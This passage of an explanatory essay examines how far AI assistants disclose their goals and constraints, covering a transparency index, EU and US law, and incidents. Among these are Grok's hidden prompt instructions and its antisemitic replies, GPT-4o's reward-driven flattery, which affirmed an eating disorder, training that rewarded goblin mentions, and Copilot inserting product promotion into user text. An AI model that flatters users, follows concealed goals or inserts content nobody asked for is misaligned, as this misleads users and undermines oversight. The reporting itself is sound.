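- It lets end users see the intermediate tokens, meaning the reasoning trace.

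The first three help users inspect goals and constraints, and the fourth may help them explain a result. The table gives the scores for the companies behind six well-known assistants. The scores date from December 2025 and concern each company's flagship model as of May 2025.

| Assistant | Company and model scored | Total out of 100 | Behaviour-policy indicators met, out of 4 | Who compiled the report |
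|---|---|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT | OpenAI, o3 | 35 | 3 | The company |
| Claude | Anthropic, Claude 4 | 46 | 4 | The researchers |
| Gemini | Google, Gemini 2.5 | 41 | 3 | The company |
| Grok | xAI, Grok 3 | 14 | 3 | The researchers |
| Meta AI | Meta, Llama 4 | 31 | 3 | The company |
| Copilot | Microsoft | Declined to take part | Not scored | None |

The paper gives Anthropic 43 points and Meta 28 in one passage, but only the totals in its table fit its overall average of 40.69.

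A company's total score does not reliably show how well it meets the two requirements. xAI shares the lowest total of all 13 companies, yet it met as many of the four behaviour-policy indicators as OpenAI, Google and Meta each did. Writer, which sells to businesses, had the second-highest total, 72, but met only two of the four. Most of the 100 points are for other disclosures, such as how much water the company used in training or how much it paid for licensed data. This information is of public interest, but a user does not need it to explain an answer.

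A company can also meet all four indicators and still tell users little. It could publish the system prompt for its phone app, add a line favouring Marlow to the unpublished prompt for its website, and still earn the point. None of the 100 indicators covers whether an assistant shows the sources of a particular answer, the searches it ran or when it stopped searching.

The index also does not show whether a published prompt or policy governs the model's answers, because the researchers record what a company discloses without checking it against the model's behaviour. Some indicators cover information that would help an auditor make this check, such as how far the company has compressed the model that customers receive, and the code and prompts needed to repeat its risk evaluations. Only IBM met the indicator for code and prompts. All 13 companies publish a log of changes to their models,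 which can alert an auditor that an earlier test may be out of date.

The average score fell from 58 in 2024 to about 41 in 2025, which Wan and colleagues describe as a deterioration. But they also rewrote the test, adding 55 new indicators, leaving only nine of the old ones unchanged, and making several stricter. For instance, a company used to earn a point for any clear description of what its model could do, and now has to list the abilities it specifically trained for. Exame therefore advises caution in comparing the two years. There is firmer evidence that companies became less willing to take part. Stanford CRFM's *The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), the project's own summary, reports that 30% of the companies the researchers approached agreed to submit reports, down from 74% a year earlier.

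The researchers also learned, almost by accident, how hard the disclosures are to find. For the six companies that sent no report, they and an AI agent each searched the public documents. The agent found relevant material that the experts had missed on 8 to 17 indicators per company, and the experts found material that the agent had missed on 4 to 16. The experts also discarded some of the agent's results as irrelevant. This difficulty matters because the 2019 definition of transparency depends on ease. Published information that specialists miss after weeks of searching is of little use to a customer with a question about a laptop.

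### How far the verdict still holds

The companies have since replaced the models that the index scored, but some of the practices behind the scores continue. OpenAI and Anthropic publish behaviour specifications. Anthropic began publishing the system prompts of its Claude apps in 2024, and xAI did the same for Grok in 2025, after an unauthorised change to the prompt produced strange replies. No maker of a voice assistant offered anything comparable in 2019. Hepenstal and colleagues claim that companies build assistants without the second requirement in mind. For inspecting goals, that is therefore no longer true of all companies.

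Companies have been slower to show the limits that apply to a particular answer. Help Net Security's *AI adoption is outpacing the safeguards around it* (2026), which summarises Stanford's annual AI Index, reports that companies often explain how to access a model but less often disclose its limitations. General warnings that an assistant can make mistakes do not fill this gap, because they are the same for every reply. The journalist who asked about ties between two companies needed to know that the assistant had read only ten search results.

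Today's assistants meet the first requirement better than Google Assistant did with its joke. They can link to web pages, and several show at least a summary of a reasoning trace, so users have something to check. But these links and traces may still leave out the real reason for an answer.

Verification has changed least, and Hepenstal and colleagues' verdict on it still applies almost unchanged. Users can correct an assistant that has misread a question, which is an improvement on Anna, but they still have no easy way to confirm that a published system prompt is the one in use.

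### Advertising as a goal

Whether a commercial aim counts as one of an assistant's goals depends on whether it changes what the assistant generates. Advertising in ChatGPT is a prominent test case. TestingCatalog's *OpenAI tests sponsored ads in ChatGPT for free US users* (2026) reports that in February 2026 OpenAI began showing advertisements to some adult users in the United States on the free version of ChatGPT and on Go, its cheaper subscription. Subscribers to the more expensive plans saw none.

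OpenAI disclosed much about how the advertisements work. They appear below replies and are labelled as sponsored. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT*, the company matches advertisements to the topic of the conversation and to the user's past chats and earlier responses to advertisements. TechInformed's *OpenAI begins testing ads in ChatGPT in the US* adds that past chats are used only if the user has personalised advertising switched on, and that when several advertisers qualify, the one most relevant to the conversation appears first. Advertisements do not appear in temporary chats or after the assistant generates an image.

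The most important disclosure is OpenAI's statement that advertisements do not influence ChatGPT's answers, which the company says it optimises for what is most helpful to the user. If this is true, a payment from Marlow would buy a labelled box under the recommendation but would not move Marlow's laptop up the list. Such a payment would differ from the bonus b in the made-up shopping assistant, which changed the recommendation itself.

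Users can check the label and the position of an advertisement by looking at the screen, but they cannot check the denial that way. OpenAI does, however, let people on the free version opt out of advertisements in exchange for fewer daily messages, which gives an outside tester a useful comparison. The tester could ask for laptop recommendations from two sets of free accounts, one with advertisements and one without, while Marlow was running a campaign. Suppose Marlow's laptops come first in a share p₁ of replies without advertisements and p₂ with them. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual 5% significance level, the tester needs about

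n = 7.85 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

conversations in each set. If the share rises from 30% to 40%, that is about 350. If it rises only from 30% to 35%, the number is about 1,370. A consumer organisation could manage either, but a customer choosing one laptop could not.

If advertising revenue had influenced training or a system prompt shared by all accounts, both sets of accounts would favour Marlow equally, so finding no difference between them would not rule out that influence. Marlow could run a better test by pausing its campaign in some weeks and not in others, but would have little reason to publish the result if it was benefiting.

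The denial also covers only one way advertising could affect an assistant. A company that earns money from advertisements has a reason to want longer and more frequent conversations, and it could train a model to end its replies with a tempting question without favouring any advertiser. There is no evidence here that OpenAI has done so. But users would need a different disclosure to rule it out, such as whether the company rewards a model in training for keeping people talking.

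Amazon has a more demanding disclosure rule for one narrow case. Outside developers who write apps for Alexa, called skills, can earn a commission by recommending products. Amazon's *Design the Product Recommendation* requires such a skill to tell customers about the commission as close as possible to the recommendation, and again each time they return to the skill. A note on the skill's information page is not enough. Unlike the laptop customer, these customers learn about the skill's financial goal when it might matter. But they still can't tell whether the commission decided the choice, because a skill could disclose it and recommend the most profitable product every time.

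### Reasons for disclosing little

Companies and researchers have offered several reasons for the limited disclosure, and these vary a good deal in quality.

The oldest explanation is that the stakes are low. Hepenstal and colleagues suggested in 2021 that companies had paid little attention to transparency because a wrong reply from a music player or a customer-service chatbot does little harm. The user also has a particular outcome in mind and can easily tell whether it has happened, as when the wrong song plays. This reasoning was sound for those products, but it depends on the user knowing roughly what the right answer looks like. People now use the same products both for trivial requests and to ask whether two companies have ties or which of two treatments works better, and they usually do not know roughly what the right answer to such questions looks like.

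A second reason for leaving out explanations is that they spoil the conversation. Hepenstal and colleagues observed that companies had concentrated on making their assistants natural and intuitive, and a user who asks for the weather forecast does not want to hear the search rules first. Huynh and colleagues concluded from their Mycroft prototype that the limits of speech did not explain why voice assistants offered so little privacy and transparency, and that the omission was a business decision. Alexa's "why" command and Pan's lightbulb icon support their conclusion about speech, because both give explanations only when the user asks. The objection is a good reason to avoid long explanations that users cannot skip, but it does not justify having none available.

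Competition is a more serious reason for secrecy. When OpenAI introduced its first reasoning model, o1, in September 2024, it cited competitive advantage as one reason for hiding the full reasoning traces. Rivals can use such traces, since researchers have found that DeepSeek R1's are effective for training other models. Wan and colleagues suggest that companies may also treat their investment in computing power as a competitive secret.

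The index team replies that companies in the same market differ too much in what they disclose for competition to be the whole explanation. IBM met all 34 indicators on data, computing and other resources, while Mistral and Midjourney met none. The reply is partly convincing, but IBM probably had less to lose from disclosure than a company that has spent far more on a leading model. IBM put the total cost of its Granite 3 8B model at about $10 million.

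Users rarely need these secrets. The journalist needs only the search queries and the retrieved pages to understand an answer, and the laptop customer needs only one sentence about Marlow to inspect a constraint. Neither disclosure would help a rival build a better model. Competition is a fair reason to withhold full traces and training methods, but a weak reason to withhold search limits or payments from sellers.

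Disclosing too much detail can also weaken security. If a company published the exact phrases its filters look for, it would help people avoid them. Wan and colleagues argue that companies can describe in general terms how they protect a model's weights from theft, with little or no loss of security. Eight of the 13 companies did so, including Anthropic and Google, which had both cited security as a reason for not disclosing other things. The same approach would work for a system prompt. The company could publish it with each sensitive line replaced by a note of its purpose, so that users knew something was missing and roughly what it did.

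The confidentiality of business customers is a harder problem. A shop that builds its adviser on another company's model usually writes its own system prompt, which may contain prices, suppliers' names or plans for a sale. The model's developer can't reasonably publish a customer's instructions. The three companies that scored highest in the index, IBM, Writer and AI21 Labs, all sell mainly to businesses, although one company that refused to take part told the researchers that this kind of transparency was not appropriate for such firms. Wan and colleagues suggest that business customers ask more searching questions because they take on the risks of the models they use.

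But that finding concerns what developers disclose about themselves, and a developer can be very open while the shop is not. The duty to mention Marlow falls more naturally on the shop, which knows about the payment. The index's scoring rules contain a sensible compromise for the developer. A company that cannot reveal information generally still earns the point if it makes clear that a contract forbids disclosure. An assistant could likewise tell customers that the shop has given it confidential instructions, and whether these affect which products it recommends.

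Wan and colleagues add another reason for withholding information, fear of lawsuits, which companies are less likely to give themselves. Developers facing copyright suits have grounds for saying little about their training data, and publishing a model's risks could help people it had harmed to sue. This explanation is plausible and fits the pattern of disclosure. All 13 companies publish their terms of use, which can help them defend themselves in court, but only four published risk evaluations when they released their models. Fear of lawsuits is still a poor justification for withholding information, because users have a strong interest in knowing about any limitation serious enough to lead to a lawsuit.

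### What European law requires

The European Union's AI Act separates the duty to tell people they are dealing with a machine from the duty to tell them how it works. Article 50 requires a company that provides a system for direct interaction with people to make sure they know it is an AI system, unless this is obvious. This duty has applied since 2 August 2026. Neither duty covers the information that one of the police analysts in Hepenstal and colleagues' second study wanted, so an assistant could announce that it is a machine at the start of every conversation without ever mentioning Marlow.

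Two other articles come closer, but they apply only to systems that the Act classes as high-risk, such as those that assess people's creditworthiness or sort job applications. Article 13 requires the provider to make such a system transparent enough for the organisation using it to interpret its output, and to supply instructions that state the system's purpose, accuracy and known limitations. Reading this information is quite close to inspecting the system's goals and constraints, but it goes to the organisation, such as a bank, and a person talking to the bank's assistant has no right to it under this article.

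Article 86 protects that person instead. Someone seriously affected by a decision, such as the refusal of a loan, can ask the organisation to explain what part the high-risk system played and what the main elements of the decision were. This right to an explanation of the result does not cover the system's other constraints or give the person a way to check whether the explanation is true.

Neither article has much practical effect yet. The National Law Review reported in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026) that an amending law had postponed the duties for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027 and, for some systems, 2 August 2028. People may also find it hard to rely on Article 86 before then, because it depends on the same high-risk classification. A general assistant that helps somebody choose a laptop is not a high-risk system.

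The Act also regulates developers of foundation models, but Wan and colleagues point out that it requires them to disclose little to the public beyond a summary of their training data. A voluntary code of practice, which companies can sign to show that they comply with the Act, encourages them to consider publishing more. Companies that had signed at least part of the code scored about 11 points higher on the index than those that had not. But the code appeared halfway through the scoring, so Wan and colleagues do not attribute the difference to it.

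The General Data Protection Regulation, an older EU law on personal data, has so far given people a stronger right to explanations. The EU's Court of Justice interpreted it in February 2025 in a case against the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria. A mobile phone company had refused a customer a €10-a-month contract after an automated credit check. The Court held that she was entitled to an explanation of the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to her data. The explanation had to be concise and intelligible, so neither a mathematical formula nor a description of every step would be enough. Telling her how far different personal data would have changed the result might be enough.

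The Court's standard resembles the first requirement, including its concern for what the listener can understand. Its suggestion about different data resembles the test with swapped sellers' names, applied to a person. If a company claims that an explanation would reveal trade secrets, it must give the information to the data protection authority or a court, which weighs the company's interest in secrecy against the person's right to an explanation. Somebody outside the company can therefore examine the secret, much as an auditor would. The right applies only to automated decisions with legal or similarly serious effects, so it covers an assistant that rejects a loan application but not one that recommends a laptop.

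The most useful rule for the laptop recommendation is in the EU's Unfair Commercial Practices Directive, a consumer law that forbids traders to show search results without clearly disclosing payments made to rank a product higher. Marlow's bonus is such a payment. It is less certain whether a single recommendation in a conversation counts as a search result, though a customer who asks for a 14-inch laptop for about £800 is plainly searching for a product.

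### Federal purchasing and California's safety law

The US rule that comes closest to requiring the disclosure of system prompts is a July 2025 executive order, *Preventing Woke AI in the Federal Government*, which covers language models that federal agencies buy. It says that models should be truthful and that developers should not build in partisan judgements without disclosing them. Companies can meet the disclosure requirement by handing over a system prompt, a specification, evaluations or similar documents. The order tells officials to avoid demanding model weights where practicable.

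The order comes close to a legal duty to let a customer inspect a model's goals, but its scope is narrow. Disclosing the system prompt is only one way to comply, so a company can choose another. The documents go to the agency that buys the model, and the public has no right to see them. The order also concerns ideological goals, so it would not obviously cover a model that favoured one laptop seller for money.

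California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers of the most advanced models to publish a framework for handling catastrophic risks, such as help with biological weapons, and to release a report with each new model. The law does not cover system prompts or everyday behaviour, so it adds little to what a user can find out about an ordinary answer. However, it forbids large developers from making materially false or misleading statements about whether they are following their own framework, and the state's attorney general can seek a civil penalty from those that do. This is one of the few provisions that address differences between stated and actual constraints.

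## Incidents that exposed undisclosed goals

Much of what the public knows about gaps between an assistant's stated and actual goals comes from visible failures. In 2025, xAI had to explain three episodes involving Grok, and OpenAI had to withdraw an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. xAI blamed Grok's behaviour on its instructions, which users can read if they have access to them, while OpenAI blamed GPT-4o's behaviour on training.

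### Grok in February and May 2025

Over the weekend of 22 and 23 February 2025, users turned on Grok 3's "Think" setting, which displays its reasoning trace, and asked who was the biggest spreader of misinformation. The trace referred to an explicit instruction not to name Donald Trump or Elon Musk, who owns Grok's developer, xAI. TechCrunch's *Grok 3 appears to have briefly censored unflattering mentions of Trump* (2025) reports reproducing this once. By Sunday morning, Grok was naming Trump again.

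Users also found the instruction itself in Grok's system prompt. It was to "ignore all sources that mention Elon Musk/Donald Trump spread misinformation" (Fortune, 2025). Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of xAI, confirmed this and said that an employee had added the line without asking anyone. He said the employee had recently joined from OpenAI and had not fully absorbed xAI's culture, and that the company removed the line as soon as users pointed it out.

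Transparency worked fairly well here. The trace described the instruction loosely, since the rule concerned sources and not names, but users could see from it why the answer looked odd and confirm the reason in the prompt. A list of sources would not have been enough, because the instruction removed sources. Every page on the list could have been genuine and relevant, and users would still not have known what was missing.

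xAI's openness had limits even then. The Decoder's *xAI alters Grok chatbot to shield Elon Musk from misinformation claims* (2025) reports that the prompt also told Grok never to display it. Babuschkin explained this as a precaution against the prompt slipping into replies by accident. In a post that has since disappeared from X, he had written that "users should be able to see what it is we're asking Grok to do".

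The second episode was much more noticeable. In the early hours of 14 May, Grok began bringing up claims of a "white genocide" in South Africa in replies on X, including replies to people who had asked about unrelated topics. Two days later, xAI responded with a statement, quoted by IT-Online, that an unauthorised change to the prompt of the Grok bot on X had "directed Grok to provide a specific response on a political topic" and had broken the company's internal policies.

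The statement did not include the text of the change. *xAI blames unnamed, unauthorized employee for chatbot introducing white genocide into conversations* notes that the only available wording came from Grok. Grok told users who asked that its prompt required it to accept the claim as real and to work it into unrelated answers. This matches what users saw but, like any after-the-fact explanation, may be inaccurate.

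If xAI's account is right, anyone who read the prompt in use that morning would have found the cause, though an official copy might not have shown it. Someone who changes a prompt without permission is unlikely to update the public version too, so publishing the prompt helps in such a case only if the published text is taken directly from the running system.

xAI promised to publish Grok's prompts on GitHub, a website for sharing code, where the public could comment on every change. It also promised an additional check before employees could alter a prompt, and constant monitoring of Grok's replies. It left at least one question open. Grok had also cast doubt on the number of people murdered in the Holocaust, and The Decoder's *xAI reverses Grok's prompt changes after racist responses* (2025) notes that xAI did not clarify whether the same change was responsible.

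### The published prompt in July

The third incident happened after xAI began publishing Grok's instructions. *Why does Grok post false, offensive things on X?* (Czopek, 2025) reports that over the weekend of 4 July, xAI changed them so that Grok would "not shy away from making claims which are politically incorrect". Another new line told Grok to assume that viewpoints in the media are biased. *Users accuse Elon Musk's Grok of a rightward tilt* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2025) reports that users read the changes and accused xAI of pushing Grok to the right. Publishing the instructions had worked as xAI said it would, and people could quote a political instruction when they objected to it.

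Grok then posted antisemitic comments, praised Hitler and called itself "MechaHitler". xAI apologised and blamed outdated instructions rather than the lines that users had been reading. Engadget's *Grok team apologizes for the chatbot's 'horrific behavior'* quotes xAI as saying that an update to code feeding the Grok bot had brought the instructions back at about 11 p.m. Pacific time on 7 July. They stayed live for 16 hours and led Grok to mirror the tone of the posts it was answering. One of the instructions described Grok as "not afraid to offend people who are politically correct".

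In *Grok 4 Heavy won't reveal its system prompt*, the blogger Willison looked for that sentence in the history of xAI's published prompts and did not find it. Quiroz-Gutierrez's article is timestamped 10:53 a.m. Eastern on 8 July, almost nine hours after the outdated instructions went live. Readers were therefore debating the published prompt while Grok was also running on other text. Like the out-of-date label on the crime database, the published prompt could be inspected but did not include all the constraints in force.

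The instructions also probably do not explain everything. The Hill's *Grok issues apology after antisemitic posts controversy* reports that xAI said the fault was "independent of the underlying language model". But a line about offending people does not mention Jews or Hitler, so the content must have come from the posts Grok was answering, from its training, or from both. Czopek concludes that training and the material Grok draws on probably played a part. Nobody outside xAI could run the obvious test of rerunning the bot with and without the outdated lines.

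### Checking the published text against the running system

After the July episode, xAI deleted the old code and put the new prompt on GitHub. By November 2025, according to the Future of Life Institute's *Indicator System Prompt Transparency* (2025), the GitHub collection covered Grok 3, Grok 4, the bot on X, a feature that explains posts, and text that xAI adds when other companies use Grok in their own software. When Willison examined the collection in July, employees were updating it by hand, and he recommended updating it automatically whenever a new prompt went live. Even with automatic updates, users would have to trust xAI unless it also supplied technical proof of which prompt was running.

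Outsiders can try to persuade an assistant to reproduce its prompt, then compare the result with the published version. Ásgeir Thor Johnson, a hobbyist in Iceland, has done this with the most popular assistants. in.gr's *«Οδηγίες συστήματος»* (2026) reports that the prompts he extracted ranged from 2,300 to 27,000 words. A close match over thousands of words would be unlikely to happen by chance.

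A match between the prompt extracted from a chatbot and the published one might not be independent evidence that the published prompt is accurate. Willison described a user of Grok 4 Heavy who asked for its prompt and received only a refusal. When the user asked whether the prompt contained instructions not to reveal it, Grok replied "Yes." This looked like a retreat from openness until other users suggested that the website had failed to display the prompt's formatting. One of them had extracted some text, but Willison pointed out that Grok might have found the ordinary Grok 4 prompt through a web search and repeated it. In that case, the extracted text would match the published text because it was copied from it. A tester would at least need to switch off search before comparing the two.

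### GPT-4o's flattery

OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o over 24 and 25 April 2025. Users soon complained that ChatGPT praised almost any idea they put to it. VentureBeat's *OpenAI rolls back ChatGPT's sycophancy and explains what went wrong* (2025) describes replies that supported delusions. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* recounts a test in which a person pretending to have an eating disorder asked for affirmations that celebrated hunger, and ChatGPT supplied them.

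OpenAI added instructions to the system prompt late on Sunday to reduce the flattery, and began restoring the previous model on Monday 28 April, which took about 24 hours. In its first public explanation, OpenAI said only that it had concentrated too much on short-term feedback. Willison (2025), in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, called that post "relatively thin". OpenAI published a much fuller account on 2 May.

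OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains that training uses several reward signals, whose relative weight shapes the model's behaviour. The April update included a new signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, changes to memory, and fresher data. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believed that together they had weakened the main signal, which had been limiting flattery.

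A made-up example shows how this can happen without anyone choosing flattery as a goal. Let q be an answer's score on the main signal, u its score from users' ratings, and w the weight of the main signal. The total reward is

R = w · q + (1 − w) · u.

Suppose a candid answer to someone's business plan has q = 0.8 and u = 0.5, while a flattering one has q = 0.6 and u = 0.9.

| Weight of the main signal, w | Reward for the candid answer | Reward for the flattering answer |
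|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.77 | 0.63 |
| 0.6 | 0.68 | 0.72 |

The flattering answer scores higher overall whenever w is below two thirds, even though the main signal scores the candid answer higher and the developer has written nothing in favour of flattery.

The cause of ChatGPT's flattery was not in its system prompt, so reading the prompt would not have revealed it. OpenAI's behaviour specification would have misled readers, since it discourages flattery. If a user had asked ChatGPT why it liked a business plan, it would probably only have listed the plan's merits.

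Verification had a better chance of exposing the flattery, since a tester could submit the same plan twice, once as the tester's own and once as a stranger's, and compare the praise. But none of the tests OpenAI used to decide on a release checked for flattery. Its other behavioural tests looked good, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it, as one would expect of people being flattered. Some expert testers had reported that the model felt slightly off, but OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong.

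OpenAI also admitted that it had not announced the update and that its release notes had too little detail about the changes. A note about the new reward signal would have given outside testers a reason to look for flattery, although they would still have had to guess the signal's effect. The failure differed from the one involving Grok's February instruction, which someone at xAI had written and therefore knew about. Flattery was not among the goals OpenAI had written down for GPT-4o, so disclosing all of them would not have revealed it.

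### Clues in the prompt to what a model has learned

The Sunday-night change to ChatGPT's prompt complicates the contrast a little. For about a day, the prompt contained instructions against a habit that came from training, so a reader could have inferred the habit from the instructions. Another example appeared in April 2026, when OpenAI published the code of a version of Codex, its programming assistant. According to Gizmodo's *'The Goblins Came Back to Haunt Us'*, the prompt contained two instructions never to talk about goblins, gremlins, raccoons, trolls, ogres, pigeons or other creatures unless they were clearly relevant.

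OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) traces the habit of mentioning goblins to an optional "Nerdy" personality in ChatGPT. The personality's system prompt included an instruction to use playful language, but the part OpenAI quotes does not mention goblins. The personality was used for 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses, which contained 66.7% of all mentions of "goblin", about 78 times the rate in other responses. OpenAI also compared answers to the same problems. In 76.2% of the datasets it examined, the reward meant to encourage the personality tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin".

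The habit then spread to answers given without the Nerdy prompt. OpenAI thinks this happened partly because it reused some of the model's answers, including ones that mentioned goblins, as examples for later training. It withdrew the personality in March 2026 and removed the reward, but GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, so OpenAI used the line in Codex's prompt as a patch.

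Mentioning goblins is harmless, and nobody has suggested a commercial or political motive. The case shows that a published prompt can reveal an odd tendency without explaining it. The cause lay in training, so readers needed OpenAI's training records to learn why the model had the tendency. OpenAI also published a command that removes the line from Codex, which gave users a limited way to test whether the instruction made a difference. xAI offered nothing similar for the July instructions.

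A similar line in Grok's prompt is more serious. In July 2025, users found Grok 4 searching X for Musk's posts, and xAI responded by publishing changes to its instructions, which Willison (2025) recorded. By May 2026, according to in.gr, the prompt included an instruction not to rely on the views of Musk or xAI when Grok was asked for its own opinion on a contentious political subject. A reader could reasonably suspect from this that the model tended to defer to Musk. But a company can add such a line only after it notices the problem, so readers can't use the prompt to discover a tendency the company has missed, as happened at first with the flattery.

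### Product tips in Copilot

A goal can also be built into the ordinary software around a model. GitHub, which Microsoft owns, lets programmers propose changes to shared code in pull requests, which their colleagues review. In March 2026, a colleague of the developer Zach Manson asked GitHub's assistant, Copilot, to fix a typo in a pull request. Copilot fixed it and added a sentence recommending that readers start Copilot tasks with Raycast, another company's app. Windows Central's *Microsoft denies injecting ads into GitHub pull requests* (2026) reports that a search found the same text in more than 11,000 pull requests. According to TechRadar's *'This is horrific'*, the text appeared as if the developers had written it.

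GitHub removed the tips and denied that they were advertisements, saying that a "programming logic issue" had made a tip appear in the wrong context. Raycast denied any advertising arrangement with Microsoft (Windows Latest, 2026), so there is no evidence of a payment like Marlow's. Still, the text promoted Copilot itself, and the user had asked only for a typo to be corrected.

If GitHub's account is right, a log of what the surrounding software added to each reply would have exposed the tips immediately, whereas Copilot's system prompt and an audit of its training would not have. The tips were labelled "START COPILOT CODING AGENT TIPS" in the pull request's underlying markup, which made them easy to count once somebody looked. One sentence in the product's description saying that Copilot might add product tips to users' text would have met the requirement to let users inspect this goal.

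### Why these cases came to light

In all these cases, the explanations came from the companies, and outsiders could check only parts of them. GitHub blamed a programming issue but, according to TechRadar, also admitted a "wrong judgement call", which suggests that somebody had decided to show the tips. The two explanations are hard to reconcile. xAI had an interest in blaming a single employee or old code instead of its model. OpenAI's account of GPT-4o is more persuasive because it includes embarrassing details, such as the ignored warnings from testers, but OpenAI called its explanation of the causes an early assessment.

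The incidents were also unusually easy to notice. The hidden rule in February concerned two of the most famous people in the world, one of whom owned the company. The May change caused a scandal because it affected answers on unrelated subjects. If it had affected only questions about South Africa, many users would probably have assumed that the replies reflected the model's opinion or the balance of its sources.

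No one can therefore estimate from these cases how common undisclosed goals are. Five known cases could mean six in total if the public notices nearly all of them, or 500 if it notices one in a hundred. Incident counts are also an unfair way to compare companies. Users caught the February instruction partly because they could read Grok's prompt, and a company that kept the same instruction in a secret prompt might have had no incident.
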